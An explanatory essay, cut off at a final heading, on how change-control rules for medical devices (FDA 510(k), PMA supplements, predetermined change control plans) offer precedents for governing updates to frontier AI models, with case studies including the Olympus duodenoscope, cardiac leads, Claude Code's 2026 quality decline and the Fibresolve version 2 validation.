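# Change control in medical devices, aviation and medicines as a precedent for AI model updates

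## Change control and AI model updates

Change control is the body of rules under which a manufacturer describes, classifies, tests and records a change to an approved product, and which settle who must authorise that change. Medical devices, aircraft and medicines all have such rules. In each field a regulator examines a product before it goes on sale, and in each the product then changes: a supplier closes, engineers find a fault, production moves to another factory. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried to define when a changed device needs a fresh submission almost since Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976, as the agency recalls in *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017). (A 510(k) is the notice that makers of most moderate-risk devices file before sale, to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market.)

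Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also change their products after release. They retrain models, rewrite the instructions that steer them, connect them to new tools and adjust their safeguards, often without changing the product's name. Any of these changes is a model update.

### Why approval attaches to a version

A regulator approves a product on evidence about a particular design, made in a particular way and tested for a particular purpose. The version the regulator assessed is the baseline, and the use it was assessed for is the intended use, or in EU law the intended purpose. The Congressional Research Service writes in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged while people use it.

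If regulators ignored later changes, their evidence would eventually describe a product that is no longer sold. They also can't safely exempt a change from review just because it looks small. The FDA's software guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), gives the example of an operating-system upgrade that disrupts device drivers and code elsewhere in the device. Software failures also tend to be systematic, and engineers can't use traditional statistics to estimate how often one will occur. The agency therefore treats every bug fix, patch and "tweak" as a design change, whatever the manufacturer calls it.

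Re-examining every change can delay improvements. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) describes software that reads medical scans and becomes less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners and their mix of patients changes. Manufacturers can address this by retraining the software on recent cases, but until recently those in the United States or the EU then had to obtain approval again, which was slow and expensive. Of 35 European certification bodies that the website Open Regulatory tracked in July 2023, only seven offered an audit within a year. The paper also cites a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data. This is limited evidence that the approval process deterred updates, because many medical AI products had been on sale for only a few years and may not have needed retraining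 yet. Still, a manufacturer that must repeat the whole approval for each improvement has a good reason to put improvements off, which leaves patients with the older model.

Regulators classify changes into categories, such as minor or major, and the category determines what evidence and approval a change needs. The FDA requires no new submission for many design changes to medical devices. It relies on the manufacturer's quality system, under which company staff must review, approve and document each change and show the records to an FDA investigator on request.

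### Five questions about any change

Regimes of change control differ in their vocabulary and their strictness, but each has to answer the same five questions.

1. What is the baseline?
2. Who classifies the change?
3. By what test?
4. What evidence and approval follow?
5. Who checks afterwards?

Suppose a company sells a bedside thermometer that sounds an alarm when an adult patient's temperature passes 38.5 °C. A regulator assessed version 1.0, which sounds the alarm within 10 seconds. Nurses complain about false alarms, so the company writes version 1.1, which waits another 20 seconds to confirm the reading. Versions 1.2 and 1.3 each add 20 seconds more.

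Each update adds 20 seconds to the previous version's delay, so the alarm takes 70 seconds in version 1.3, compared with 10 in version 1.0. The FDA tells manufacturers to compare each changed device with the one in their most recently cleared submission, and to submit again once the cumulative effect of small changes crosses the threshold. If the company only had to compare each version with the one before it, it could change the product by any amount through a series of updates that each looked trivial.

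The company might classify a change itself (self-classification), or the regulator might do it. The regulator might also authorise company staff or an outside body to make findings on its behalf (delegation). The company's engineers know the code best, but the company also loses most from a delay. Under the 510(k) rules, the company makes the initial decision.

The American rule requires a new submission for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", even if the manufacturer does not expect it to harm patients. The slower alarm could therefore qualify, since the FDA names response times among the performance specifications that a software change may affect. A change intended to improve clinical outcomes significantly will probably need a new submission too, because a large improvement is also a large departure from what the agency examined. The rule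 also covers major changes in intended use, even when the code stays the same. If the company began selling the thermometer for newborn babies, the evidence gathered on adults would no longer be sufficient.

If the company classes version 1.1 as minor, it tests the new software, records its reasons and ships. If it classes the change as major, it might have to gather alarm times from several hundred feverish patients, send the data to the regulator and wait. An American manufacturer may not sell a changed device that needs a new 510(k) until the FDA has cleared it. Under intermediate arrangements, a company may notify the regulator and proceed, or get advance permission for a list of planned changes.

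The last question is how regulators find mistakes. If the company wrongly filed version 1.1 as minor, the error goes unnoticed until an inspector opens the file or a hospital reports a late alarm. A demanding test does little good unless someone checks how companies apply it.

### What can change in a released AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Its core is a set of weights, numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer builds a product around the weights, and a change to either can alter what users get.

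Further training changes a model's weights. The developer may add new data, or reward some kinds of answer and discourage others, and the effects can spread beyond the behaviour it meant to change. González and colleagues describe a form of this in medical imaging called catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that simply continues training on new cases adapts too strongly to them and loses some of what it had learned. A developer may also replace the whole set of weights by putting a new model behind an old product name, and customers may see no sign of the change.

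Neither a new system prompt nor new tools change the model's weights. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places ahead of each user's conversation. Tools are outside programs that the model can call, for example to search the web or run code. They extend what the model can do with the same weights. With the right tool, a model that could only draft an email can also send it.

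A developer can change a model's safeguards by training it to refuse certain requests, which changes the weights, or by adjusting a separate filter on requests and answers, which does not. The case for releasing a model can depend heavily on its safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), multiple developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. If such a developer later loosened its filter, the weights would be identical to those it had tested, but there would be less reason to think the release acceptable.

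Developers can also change a model without altering its weights by adjusting ordinary settings such as reasoning effort, which controls how much intermediate work the model does before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes significant recent gains in capability to techniques that let models use more computing power on these intermediate steps, so a developer who lowers the setting can expect to lose some of that gain.

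In the spring of 2026, the behaviour of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, changed although the weights of the underlying Claude models did not. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March because the interface seemed to freeze while the model worked. On 26 March, the trade publication LeadDev reported, a bug began to make the model discard its reasoning history in the middle of a session, so that it appeared forgetful. On 16 April, to make the model less wordy, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words. Coding quality fell measurably, and the company withdrew the instruction four days later.

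The three changes reached different shares of users on different schedules, and together they looked like a broad, erratic decline. Anthropic wrote that its staff at first found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback, and that neither internal use nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. A rule that applied only to new weights would not have covered any of the three changes, and reviewing each change separately might have missed their combined effect. This is why the FDA asks device manufacturers to assess simultaneous changes both separately and together.

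### A comparison, not a legal description

Most frontier models have no prior government approval, so a new version is an "update to an approved product" only by analogy, not in law. The closest equivalent to an approved baseline is the version the developer tested before release, using tests it chose itself.

Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime that requires a minimum of experiment and makes a government licence depend partly or wholly on the results. They doubt that it would suit frontier AI if applied simplistically. American law has no such regime for frontier AI. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers may give the government access to their most capable models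 for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to *What Are Frontier AI Models*, by the think tank Third Way, the EU, California and New York have passed laws that require documentation and reports but not permission to release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious federal bills on frontier AI in early December 2026. One would require approval before release, but none is law.

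Some observers think the label "voluntary" no longer fits well. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, points to events of June and July 2026. The Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Officials decided when the public could use these models, so "no approval" is too simple an account of American practice. Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center's article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the administration had not published its framework and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The American system still falls short of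 what change control needs, because without a published test or a public record of what officials assessed, outsiders cannot tell what the baseline is or whether a later change to the same model would bring it back for review.

The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, though apparently none used generative AI, the kind that writes text or produces images.

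### Three meanings of re-evaluation

When a company or legislator says that someone should "re-evaluate" a changed model, the word can mean three things. The first is repeating tests, where engineers run the old version's tests on the new one and compare the scores. The second is renewing a risk judgement, where somebody considers whether the product is still safe enough for its use, given the test results and whatever the tests leave out. The third is seeking permission again, where the company must wait for an outside body to agree before it ships.

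The FDA treats testing, judgement and permission separately for device software. The manufacturer first judges whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If not, routine testing must confirm that judgement, and the manufacturer must reconsider it if a result is unexpected. If so, the manufacturer must file a new 510(k), even if every test comes out as planned. For the thermometer, passing the software tests on version 1.3 would show that the alarm sounds after 70 seconds, as designed. The company would still have to judge whether 70 seconds is too long for a feverish patient, and the FDA's rules would determine whether it could release the change based on its own judgement.

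With AI models, the first meaning is the easiest to satisfy and can reassure people too much. Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce the faults that users reported in Claude Code, so a good score on them could not have shown whether the product was still as good as before. At the other end, renewed permission for an updated frontier model is so far only a proposal in the United States. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before first release and again before deployment after "substantial modifications", according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying a model,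 but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

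## Self-classified changes to medical devices

When an American manufacturer wants to change a medical device and the FDA has not already authorised a plan for that change, the company's staff make the first decision about what the law requires. Their options depend on how the device reached the market.

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most makers of Class II (moderate-risk) devices file a 510(k). According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA then compares the device's intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing with those of a device already on the market. Class III covers life-sustaining devices, implants, and others with a potentially unreasonable risk of injury. These need premarket approval (PMA), for which the maker must supply clinical evidence about the device itself. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical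 Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) puts Class III at about 1% of the nearly 3,000 devices the FDA authorises each year.

### The test for a new 510(k)

Section 807.81(a)(3) of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR) requires a new 510(k) submission for a change to a 510(k) device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. Its examples include significant changes in material, energy source and manufacturing process. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "significantly" or "major", and the FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret these words differently.

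The FDA has tried to narrow that disagreement with guidance, which binds neither side. It issued the first version in 1997 and proposed a replacement in 2011. Industry claimed that the new text would multiply the number of submissions, and in 2012 Congress withdrew it by statute, a step that the law firm Sidley (2017) called extraordinary. The FDA issued the current guidance in October 2017 as two documents, one for software changes and one for other changes. It wrote that neither was meant to change its policy significantly, so the threshold has stayed roughly where it was in 1997. The FDA still listed the software document as final in June 2026.

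Under the general guidance, a manufacturer first asks whether it intends the change to be a significant improvement. If so, it probably has to file and can stop there. If not, it works through separate flowcharts for labelling, for technology and performance, and for materials. Laboratory tests on patient samples have their own chart. One decision can lead to several charts. The FDA gives the example of a company that starts stamping a metal part instead of machining it. Stamping requires a different grade of stainless steel and alters the part's dimensional tolerances, so the company has to assess both the material and the engineering.

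For some labelling changes, the need for a new 510(k) depends on the direction of the change. A company that relabels a single-use device as reusable will probably need one, but a company that relabels a reusable device as single-use probably won't, because the original assessment of repeated use already covered the risks of using the device once. The FDA treats a move from prescription to over-the-counter sale like a move from single-use to reusable, since patients at home may need different instructions than doctors do.

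Many of the questions require a risk-based assessment, in which risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Suppose a company makes a catheter, a thin tube that doctors insert into the body, and gives it a new coating that might flake off. If flaking was impossible before and the risk would be unacceptable without countermeasures, the FDA counts it as a new risk. Suppose instead that the company makes the tube's wall thinner, which makes the existing risk of breakage more likely. That risk is significantly modified if its score, acceptability category or duration changes. Either finding means that the company probably needs a new 510(k). The company's own staff assign the scores, so an optimistic estimate can decide the classification.

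The threshold for software is the same, but the questions are different. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, summarised them from the 2016 draft, and the final text kept the same outline. A change normally needs no submission if it only strengthens cybersecurity or only returns the device to its last cleared specification. The company will probably have to file if the change could cause or alter a hazardous situation, calls for a new risk control or affects how the device functions clinically. The slower alarm in the thermometer example is neither a security fix nor a return to specification, and it delays a warning that nurses rely on, so its maker would struggle to justify not filing.

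### Letters to file

If the analysis ends in "documentation", the manufacturer records its reasons, keeps the record and ships the changed device. The industry calls this record a letter to file. The manufacturer does not send it to anyone, so the FDA does not countersign it and may not know that it exists.

An FDA investigator can still ask for the record later, and the Quality Management System Regulation requires the manufacturer to keep it. This regulation took effect on 2 February 2026 and incorporates the international standard ISO 13485. The FDA considers the new requirements substantially similar to those they replaced.

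The FDA also asks the company to describe earlier unsubmitted changes in its next 510(k) if they concern matters that the first 510(k) covered. The company would therefore describe a new warning on the label, but not a different resistor on a circuit board, because it never listed its resistors. A company that plans several changes at once can ship those that need no clearance while it waits for a decision on the others, as long as the changes can work independently.

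If the company does file, it must include data showing that it considered how the change might affect safety and effectiveness, according to the government's online edition of the regulation (eCFR). For certain changes to a manufacturer's own device, the FDA offers a "Special 510(k)", which it aims to process within 30 days instead of the usual 90. The faster review gives companies less reason to convince themselves that a letter to file is enough.

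### Changes to devices with premarket approval

Class III devices fall under a stricter rule, 21 CFR 814.39. A manufacturer generally needs the FDA's approval before making any change that affects safety or effectiveness, whether or not the effect is significant, and applies for it by filing a supplement to the original PMA. The company is still primarily responsible for deciding whether a supplement is necessary.

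Supplements come in several kinds. Dubin and colleagues counted those that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2021 for 373 devices originally approved from 2008 to 2019.

| Route | Typical change | Condition for going ahead | Number (share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel-track supplement | New uses, some major design changes | FDA approval, with clinical data | 132 (1.2%) |
| 180-day supplement | Major design changes, labelling | FDA approval | 1,801 (16.7%) |
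| Real-time supplement | Minor design changes | FDA approval, usually after a joint discussion | 1,239 (11.5%) |
| Special supplement | Labelling or production changes that improve safety | Filing with the FDA; the company need not wait for approval | 354 (3.3%) |
| 30-day notice | Manufacturing methods | No objection from the FDA within 30 days; otherwise the notice may become a 135-day supplement | 7,250 (67.3%) |
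| Annual report | Changes that do not affect safety or effectiveness | None; the company reports the change afterwards | Outside the count |

The annual report is the closest counterpart to a letter to file, except that the company has to tell the FDA what it did. Above that level, the FDA sees every change but examines some more closely than others. Only panel-track supplements always require clinical data. Of the 1,635 supplements for changes to design or components, 997 took the real-time route, which implies that companies and the FDA regarded most design changes as minor. Dubin and colleagues found this worth investigating because design was also the most common cause of recalls in their sample, accounting for 29% of all recalls and more than half of those in the most dangerous category.

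### The Olympus duodenoscope

A duodenoscope is a flexible tube that doctors pass through a patient's mouth into the top of the small intestine, usually to treat the bile and pancreatic ducts. A small lever at the tip, the elevator, steers instruments into place. Hospitals reuse each scope, disinfecting it between patients. On earlier Olympus models, the wire that moves the elevator ran through an open channel that staff had to flush. Olympus sealed this channel in its TJF-Q180V, which went on sale in the United States in 2010. The company judged that the redesign did not require a new 510(k) and sold the scope without one.

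The FDA later disagreed and asked for a submission. The trade journalist Newmarker reports that the agency disclosed the missing clearance in early 2015, when news of infections was already spreading. That March, as part of the FDA's review, Olympus issued new, validated instructions for cleaning the scope by hand. Despite the usual ban on selling uncleared devices, the FDA let the company keep selling the scope in the meantime because it worried that hospitals would run short. In January 2016 the agency cleared a version with a modified seal, and Olympus recalled the older scopes for repair.

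Senate staff linked closed-channel duodenoscopes to at least 25 incidents between 2012 and spring 2015, in which antibiotic-resistant infections sickened at least 250 patients worldwide. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *FDA Document Suggests Higher Number of Duodenoscope Incidents Than Previously Reported* (2016) repeats this count and cites an FDA document that suggests there were more incidents. The Senate count covers all closed-channel scopes, so it does not isolate the effect of Olympus's redesign. The FDA also issued warnings to Fujifilm and Pentax and ordered all three companies to study their scopes in use.

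Contaminated duodenoscopes carried bacteria between patients, sometimes even when hospital staff had followed the cleaning instructions. Olympus also sold the TJF-Q180V without a clearance that the FDA considered necessary. Critics alleged that the sealed channel made the scope more dangerous than its predecessor, because fluid could get past the seal into a space that staff could not clean. The infection counts are not enough to test this claim, because the elevator has hard-to-clean crevices in both designs. A fair comparison would need infection rates for both under similar conditions.

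A 510(k) review in 2010 might not have prevented the outbreaks. The later review produced better cleaning instructions, which suggests that an earlier one might have helped. But by 2015 the reviewers knew about the infections and where to look, whereas in 2010 they would have had only the company's tests and a comparison with older scopes.

Olympus later pleaded guilty to three counts of distributing misbranded devices and paid an $80 million fine. According to the FDA, the case concerned the company's failure to file adequate reports on infections in Europe in 2012 and 2013. The charges were not about the missing 510(k), and the plea does not establish that the redesign caused the infections. The case is still relevant to self-classification because the reports of harm that could expose a wrong decision not to file also come largely from the company, and here both the filing decision and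 the reporting failed.

### How small changes accumulate

A company can also classify every change correctly and still end up with a device very different from the one the FDA first examined. *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) used the FDA's database to count every original PMA and supplement for pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and related devices from 1979 to 2012. The FDA approved 77 original applications and 5,829 supplements in that period. The median was 50 supplements per original approval, and the middle half had between 23 and 87.

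Many of these supplements covered only manufacturing changes that did not affect the device's design. Excluding those, each approval gained an average of 2.6 supplements a year. Approvals stayed active through successive supplements for a median of 15 years, which at that rate comes to about 39 changes. About 37% of all supplements changed the device's design.

Rome and colleagues examined the 180-day supplements that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2012 to see how much clinical evidence supported the larger changes. Only 15 of the 64 (23%) included new clinical data. This percentage applies to one type of supplement over three years, not to all 5,829 supplements, many of which involved changes that no one would test on patients.

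A device change without clinical data may still have other evidence behind it. In *Quality of evidence behind FDA approvals varies widely*, McCarthy reports the researchers' caution that their results do not show that the FDA reviews supplements inadequately. In some cases, laboratory tests are better than clinical trials. For example, a machine can quickly apply years' worth of mechanical stress to a defibrillator lead, the wire that connects the device to the heart.

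Two such leads nevertheless failed badly. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis reached the market through a 180-day supplement, and St. Jude Medical's Riata through a real-time supplement, the route for minor design changes. Both descended from devices that the FDA had approved in the mid-1990s, and each of those approvals had at least 80 supplements by 2012. Doctors had implanted the leads in hundreds of thousands of patients before the recalls of 2007 and 2011. Dubin and colleagues report that investigators linked the leads to multiple deaths. The FDA had approved the changes to both leads, so self-classification alone cannot explain the failures.

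Dubin and colleagues also found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. The study was observational, so it does not prove that the changes caused the recalls. Doctors may use some devices more often, which gives the makers more reasons to modify them and more chances to discover faults. Makers may also file more supplements for faulty devices because they keep trying to fix them.

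The FDA's records make it hard to tell these explanations apart. In 2010, for example, the agency approved a change to a part called the bend relief on the HeartMate II, a pump that assists a failing heart. A recall followed in 2012 because bend reliefs were coming loose. The recall database describes the fault but not the earlier change.

Changes can accumulate by pushing the same property in one direction, as with the thermometer's growing delay, or by interacting. For example, a thinner wire may be safe inside the old insulation, and softer insulation may be safe around the old wire, but the new wire and insulation may wear out quickly together. Harvard Medical School's *New study by HMS student evaluates FDA approval of cardiac devices* reports that the cardiac study found that successive small changes can lead to a device that looks very different from the original.

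For 510(k) devices, comparison with the last cleared version limits this drift but does not stop it, because every clearance sets a new baseline. If the FDA has never cleared a change, the baseline is the device as it first lawfully reached the market. Suppose the catheter's wall is 1.00 mm thick, each change makes it 0.04 mm thinner, and a total loss of 0.10 mm from the baseline requires a new 510(k). The company can record the first two changes in letters to file, but the third brings the loss to 0.12 mm, so the company has to submit a 510(k). If the FDA clears the new version, the company measures its next change from 0.88 mm. After five such clearances, the wall is 0.40 mm thick. The FDA would have reviewed the catheter five times, but the rule would not require the company to compare the latest version with the original.

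## Predetermined change control plans

Under the ordinary device rules, a manufacturer designs a change, decides whether the change needs the FDA's permission and, if so, waits for that permission before making it. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review planned changes in advance. When the company applies to sell the device, it lists the changes it expects to make later and the tests each one must pass. The FDA authorises the plan together with the device, and the company can then make those changes without a new submission.

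The thermometer's maker, for example, might ask in advance for permission to raise the alarm's total delay to as much as 30 seconds, provided the new version still catches every fever in a set of recorded temperature readings. Version 1.1 takes 30 seconds, so the company could release it as soon as it passed that test. Version 1.2 takes 50 seconds and would need a new submission. Because the limit applies to the total delay, the company couldn't get around it by splitting the change into smaller steps.

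### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA used similar arrangements before it had a name for them. In the webinar *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, FDA staff members Paulsen, Drzewiecki and Ryans (2024) pointed to older guidance that covered certain changes to expiry dates and the use of laboratory tests with additional instruments.

The FDA introduced the term "predetermined change control plan" in April 2019, in a discussion paper about medical software that uses machine learning. The agency authorised an early plan in February 2020, for the ultrasound software Caption Guidance, before Congress had passed legislation on such plans.

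The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, enacted on 29 December 2022, added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Manufacturers no longer need a PMA supplement or new 510(k) for a change that is consistent with a predetermined change control plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The section applies to all devices, with or without AI. It also allows the FDA to require that a plan include labelling for the device as it changes, performance requirements for the changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended.

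Section 515C also limits the problem of moving baselines. If the older device in a 510(k) comparison has a plan, the applicant must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. This prevents a change the agency has never examined from becoming the standard for another manufacturer's product. But once the FDA clears a later 510(k) for the modified device, that version can serve as the comparison.

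The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the agency expects from AI devices. The FDA proposed the guidance in April 2023, made it final on 4 December 2024, and reissued it under the same title in August 2025. The reissue changed only the legal source of the definition of AI. The 2024 text had taken its definition from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked, so the FDA switched to the definition in the National AI Initiative Act.

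### The three parts of a plan

A plan contains a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The FDA summarises the description as "what" the manufacturer intends the algorithm to become, and the protocol as "how" it will change while remaining safe and effective.

In the description, the manufacturer lists each planned change, gives the reason for it and specifies how the device should perform afterwards. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For example, "Retrain the algorithm on scans from two additional makes of scanner, without loss of accuracy on the existing ones" comes closer to what the agency wants than "Improve the algorithm", which would be too vague.

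The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device and whether every customer will get the same version. If a hospital will receive software adjusted to its own patients, for example, the plan has to explain which local conditions justify the difference. The FDA will consider plans that let software update itself without human review, but it regards these as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set firm limits on what the software may change. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing adaptive medical AI, describes devices on the market as generally locked after authorisation, so self-updating devices remain mostly theoretical.

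The modification protocol covers data, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The manufacturer has to address all four for every change in the plan.

In the data section, the company explains how it will collect and separate three sets of data. Engineers use training data to build the model, tuning data to choose between candidate versions, and test data to measure how well the chosen version works. They must never train the model on the test data. The FDA also generally wants the test data to come from several sites that did not supply the training or tuning data. A model can learn the quirks of one hospital's scanners, and a test at the same hospital would then overstate how well the model works elsewhere.

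The company states the objective of retraining, which parts of the model may change and what would trigger retraining. A trigger might be a certain number of new cases, or evidence that the patients or scanners have changed.

The performance evaluation sets out the tests and acceptance criteria, which the company must fix in advance. The company tests each change separately, then tests the device with all the planned changes together. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains that this is meant to ensure that no single change harms the device's overall performance. Testing the changes together could also catch harmful interactions, like the one between the thinner wire and the softer insulation.

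In the update procedures, the company explains how it will install the new version, revise the labelling, train users if necessary and watch for problems afterwards. In its 2023 draft, the FDA asked for "real-world monitoring". In the final text, it asks for post-market surveillance plans, which may include such monitoring, and Baumhardt reads this as a more formal requirement. Monitoring matters because a model can get worse so gradually that nobody files an incident report. *AEGIS* argues that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture this because gradual decline does not count as a reportable event.

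The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including the risk of bias against some patients. According to Baumhardt, the company compares the device with and without each change, explains how its tests will keep the device safe, considers how one change affects another, and describes the cumulative effect of all the changes. The FDA therefore sees an estimate of that effect before the first update.

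### Which changes a plan may include

A PCCP is only for changes that would otherwise need a new submission. For AI devices, the FDA gives several examples of suitable changes:

- retraining on new data from the same patient population and the same kind of signal, to improve accuracy;
- accepting images from new makes or models of scanner;
- adding a limited new input, such as the patient's age;
- authorising the device for a specific subgroup within the population it already covers, after retraining on more data from that subgroup.

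Section 515C requires every planned change to keep the device within its intended use. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to the device the FDA compared it with. The agency generally wants the "indications for use" to stay the same, meaning the disease or condition the device addresses and the patients it is meant for. An exception might be a change that names an additional device or component for use with the original device.

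The FDA's reason is that it would struggle to judge most new indications in advance. When it authorises a plan to retrain lung software on more scans from adults, it has evidence of how the software performs on adults, and the acceptance criteria can refer to it. If the company planned to extend the software to children, the agency would have no comparable baseline. Children's lungs differ from adults', and a doctor might act differently on the result. A criterion such as "at least 85% accuracy" would not show whether 85% was good enough for the new patients.

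In their webinar, Paulsen and colleagues listed changes that the FDA considered generally unsuitable for a plan in its draft guidance for all devices. They include a new patient population, a new energy type, a move from prescription to over-the-counter sale, and most changes that may need new clinical data. Manufacturers also generally can't use a plan for changes that address a recall or safety problem. A quick repair would benefit patients, but a safety problem may mean that the original assessment, on which the company based its plan, missed something.

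The FDA may accept a change in one device's plan and reject it in another's, depending on the risks. If the FDA can't resolve its objections to a plan and the company withdraws it, the agency may authorise the device without the plan.

### When a change fails its tests or departs from the plan

Suppose a company retrains its software under an authorised plan and the new version misses an acceptance criterion. The protocol should commit the company to recording the failure and not releasing the change if the failure is "unresolvable". If the company can fix the problem, it may retest and then release the change. Baumhardt notes that the final guidance added this distinction. A failure also does not count as unresolvable if the company traces it to something unrelated to the plan, perhaps a corrupted data file.

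This flexibility is sensible when a test itself goes wrong, but if a company keeps adjusting its software and retesting it on the same data, one version may eventually pass by luck. The company's staff decide whether a failure is resolvable, so the record of failed attempts is important evidence for an inspector.

The FDA calls it a deviation when a company does not or cannot follow its plan, for example because it used the wrong data or released a version that had missed its criteria. Deciding against a planned change, or submitting it for ordinary review, is not a deviation. A significant change that departs from the plan will probably need a new submission, even if the plan lists that type of change. Selling the changed device without one would generally make it "adulterated and misbranded", legal terms for products that companies may not sell. The FDA could then seize the devices or seek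 a court order.

The manufacturer also needs new authorisation to change the plan itself. The FDA lists the plan's title and version number in its authorisation letter, so the manufacturer cannot quietly rewrite the acceptance criteria after a disappointing test.

Under a PCCP, the company still classifies its own changes, but it applies a narrower test. Instead of judging whether a change "could significantly affect" safety, its staff check whether the change is listed in the plan and has passed the tests set out there. This leaves less room for optimistic judgement and makes their answer easier for an inspector to check. However, the FDA does not see the results before release. The company produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keeps it on file. If it later applies for some other change, it should summarise the changes it has made under the plan, but the FDA does not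 intend to re-examine whether they were adequate.

### Fibresolve version 2

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs for no known reason. IPF is hard to tell apart from more than 200 other lung diseases, and doctors sometimes have to remove a piece of lung to be sure. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024 through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the authorisation included the change control plan under which the manufacturer, IMVARIA, developed version 2.

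Version 1 analyses only a chest computed tomography (CT) scan, using a convolutional neural network, which examines an image through small local filters. Version 2 keeps this network and adds a vision transformer, which divides the scan into patches and weighs how each patch relates to all the others. The transformer also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath). Version 2 combines the results of both models. If the additional data are missing, it falls back on version 1.

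Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe all these changes as one pre-specified modification. The FDA also gives age as an example of an input that a plan may add. But adding a second model with a different architecture is a much larger change than retraining the first on new scans, and Fibresolve shows how far a company may redesign a device's internals under a plan.

The researchers ran both versions of the software on the same 300 patients from two American centres, 83 with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) and 217 with other lung diseases. Sensitivity is the share of patients with IPF whom the software correctly identifies as having it, and specificity is the share of patients without IPF whom it correctly identifies as not having it.

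| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan set a non-inferiority margin of minus 10 percentage points, the largest loss of performance version 2 could show and still count as no worse than version 1. The researchers estimated the uncertainty by drawing 3,000 random samples from the 300 patients and recalculating the differences between the versions each time. Version 2 would pass if the lower end of each resulting interval was above −10. The lower ends were −1.2 and −0.5, so it passed comfortably.

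The results do not show that version 2 is better. Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no improvement or a slight loss. The two versions agreed on 96.7% of patients, so any difference in their results comes from about ten people. The published figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of those and version 1 about two. Of the 300 patients, 29 had no measurement of forced vital capacity. Version 2 used the old model for them, so the two versions could not have disagreed.

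A margin of 10 points is generous for software that starts with a sensitivity of 41%. A fall to 32% would be within the margin, but the software would then miss seven or eight more of the 83 patients with IPF. The researchers based the margin on the lower end of the interval for version 1's performance, which for sensitivity was 31%. The margin therefore depends on how precisely an earlier study measured the software, and not directly on how many missed diagnoses patients should accept. As a second safeguard, the plan also required version 2 to meet the original device's targets for sensitivity and specificity. The study tested for a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. A specificity of 78% would have been within the margin but below the target.

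Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because neither version gets easier cases. But the cohort came from PUFAIR, the study that had supported version 1's authorisation, so its results were already known when IMVARIA developed version 2. Although the researchers report that none of these patients appeared in the training data, a company that tests successive versions on one group may gradually favour designs that happen to suit that group. The cases also came from collections assembled between 2005 and 2018, and 85.7% of the patients were White. A test on recent patients from other hospitals would give a better idea of how version 2 performs now.

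The study also has at least one author affiliated with IMVARIA, the manufacturer. The paper describes the full architecture and training procedure as proprietary, so independent researchers could not rebuild version 2 to check the result. Manufacturers normally produce the evidence for their own devices, but when a change is made under a plan, no FDA reviewer checks that evidence before release, which makes independent replication more valuable.

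### How many devices have plans

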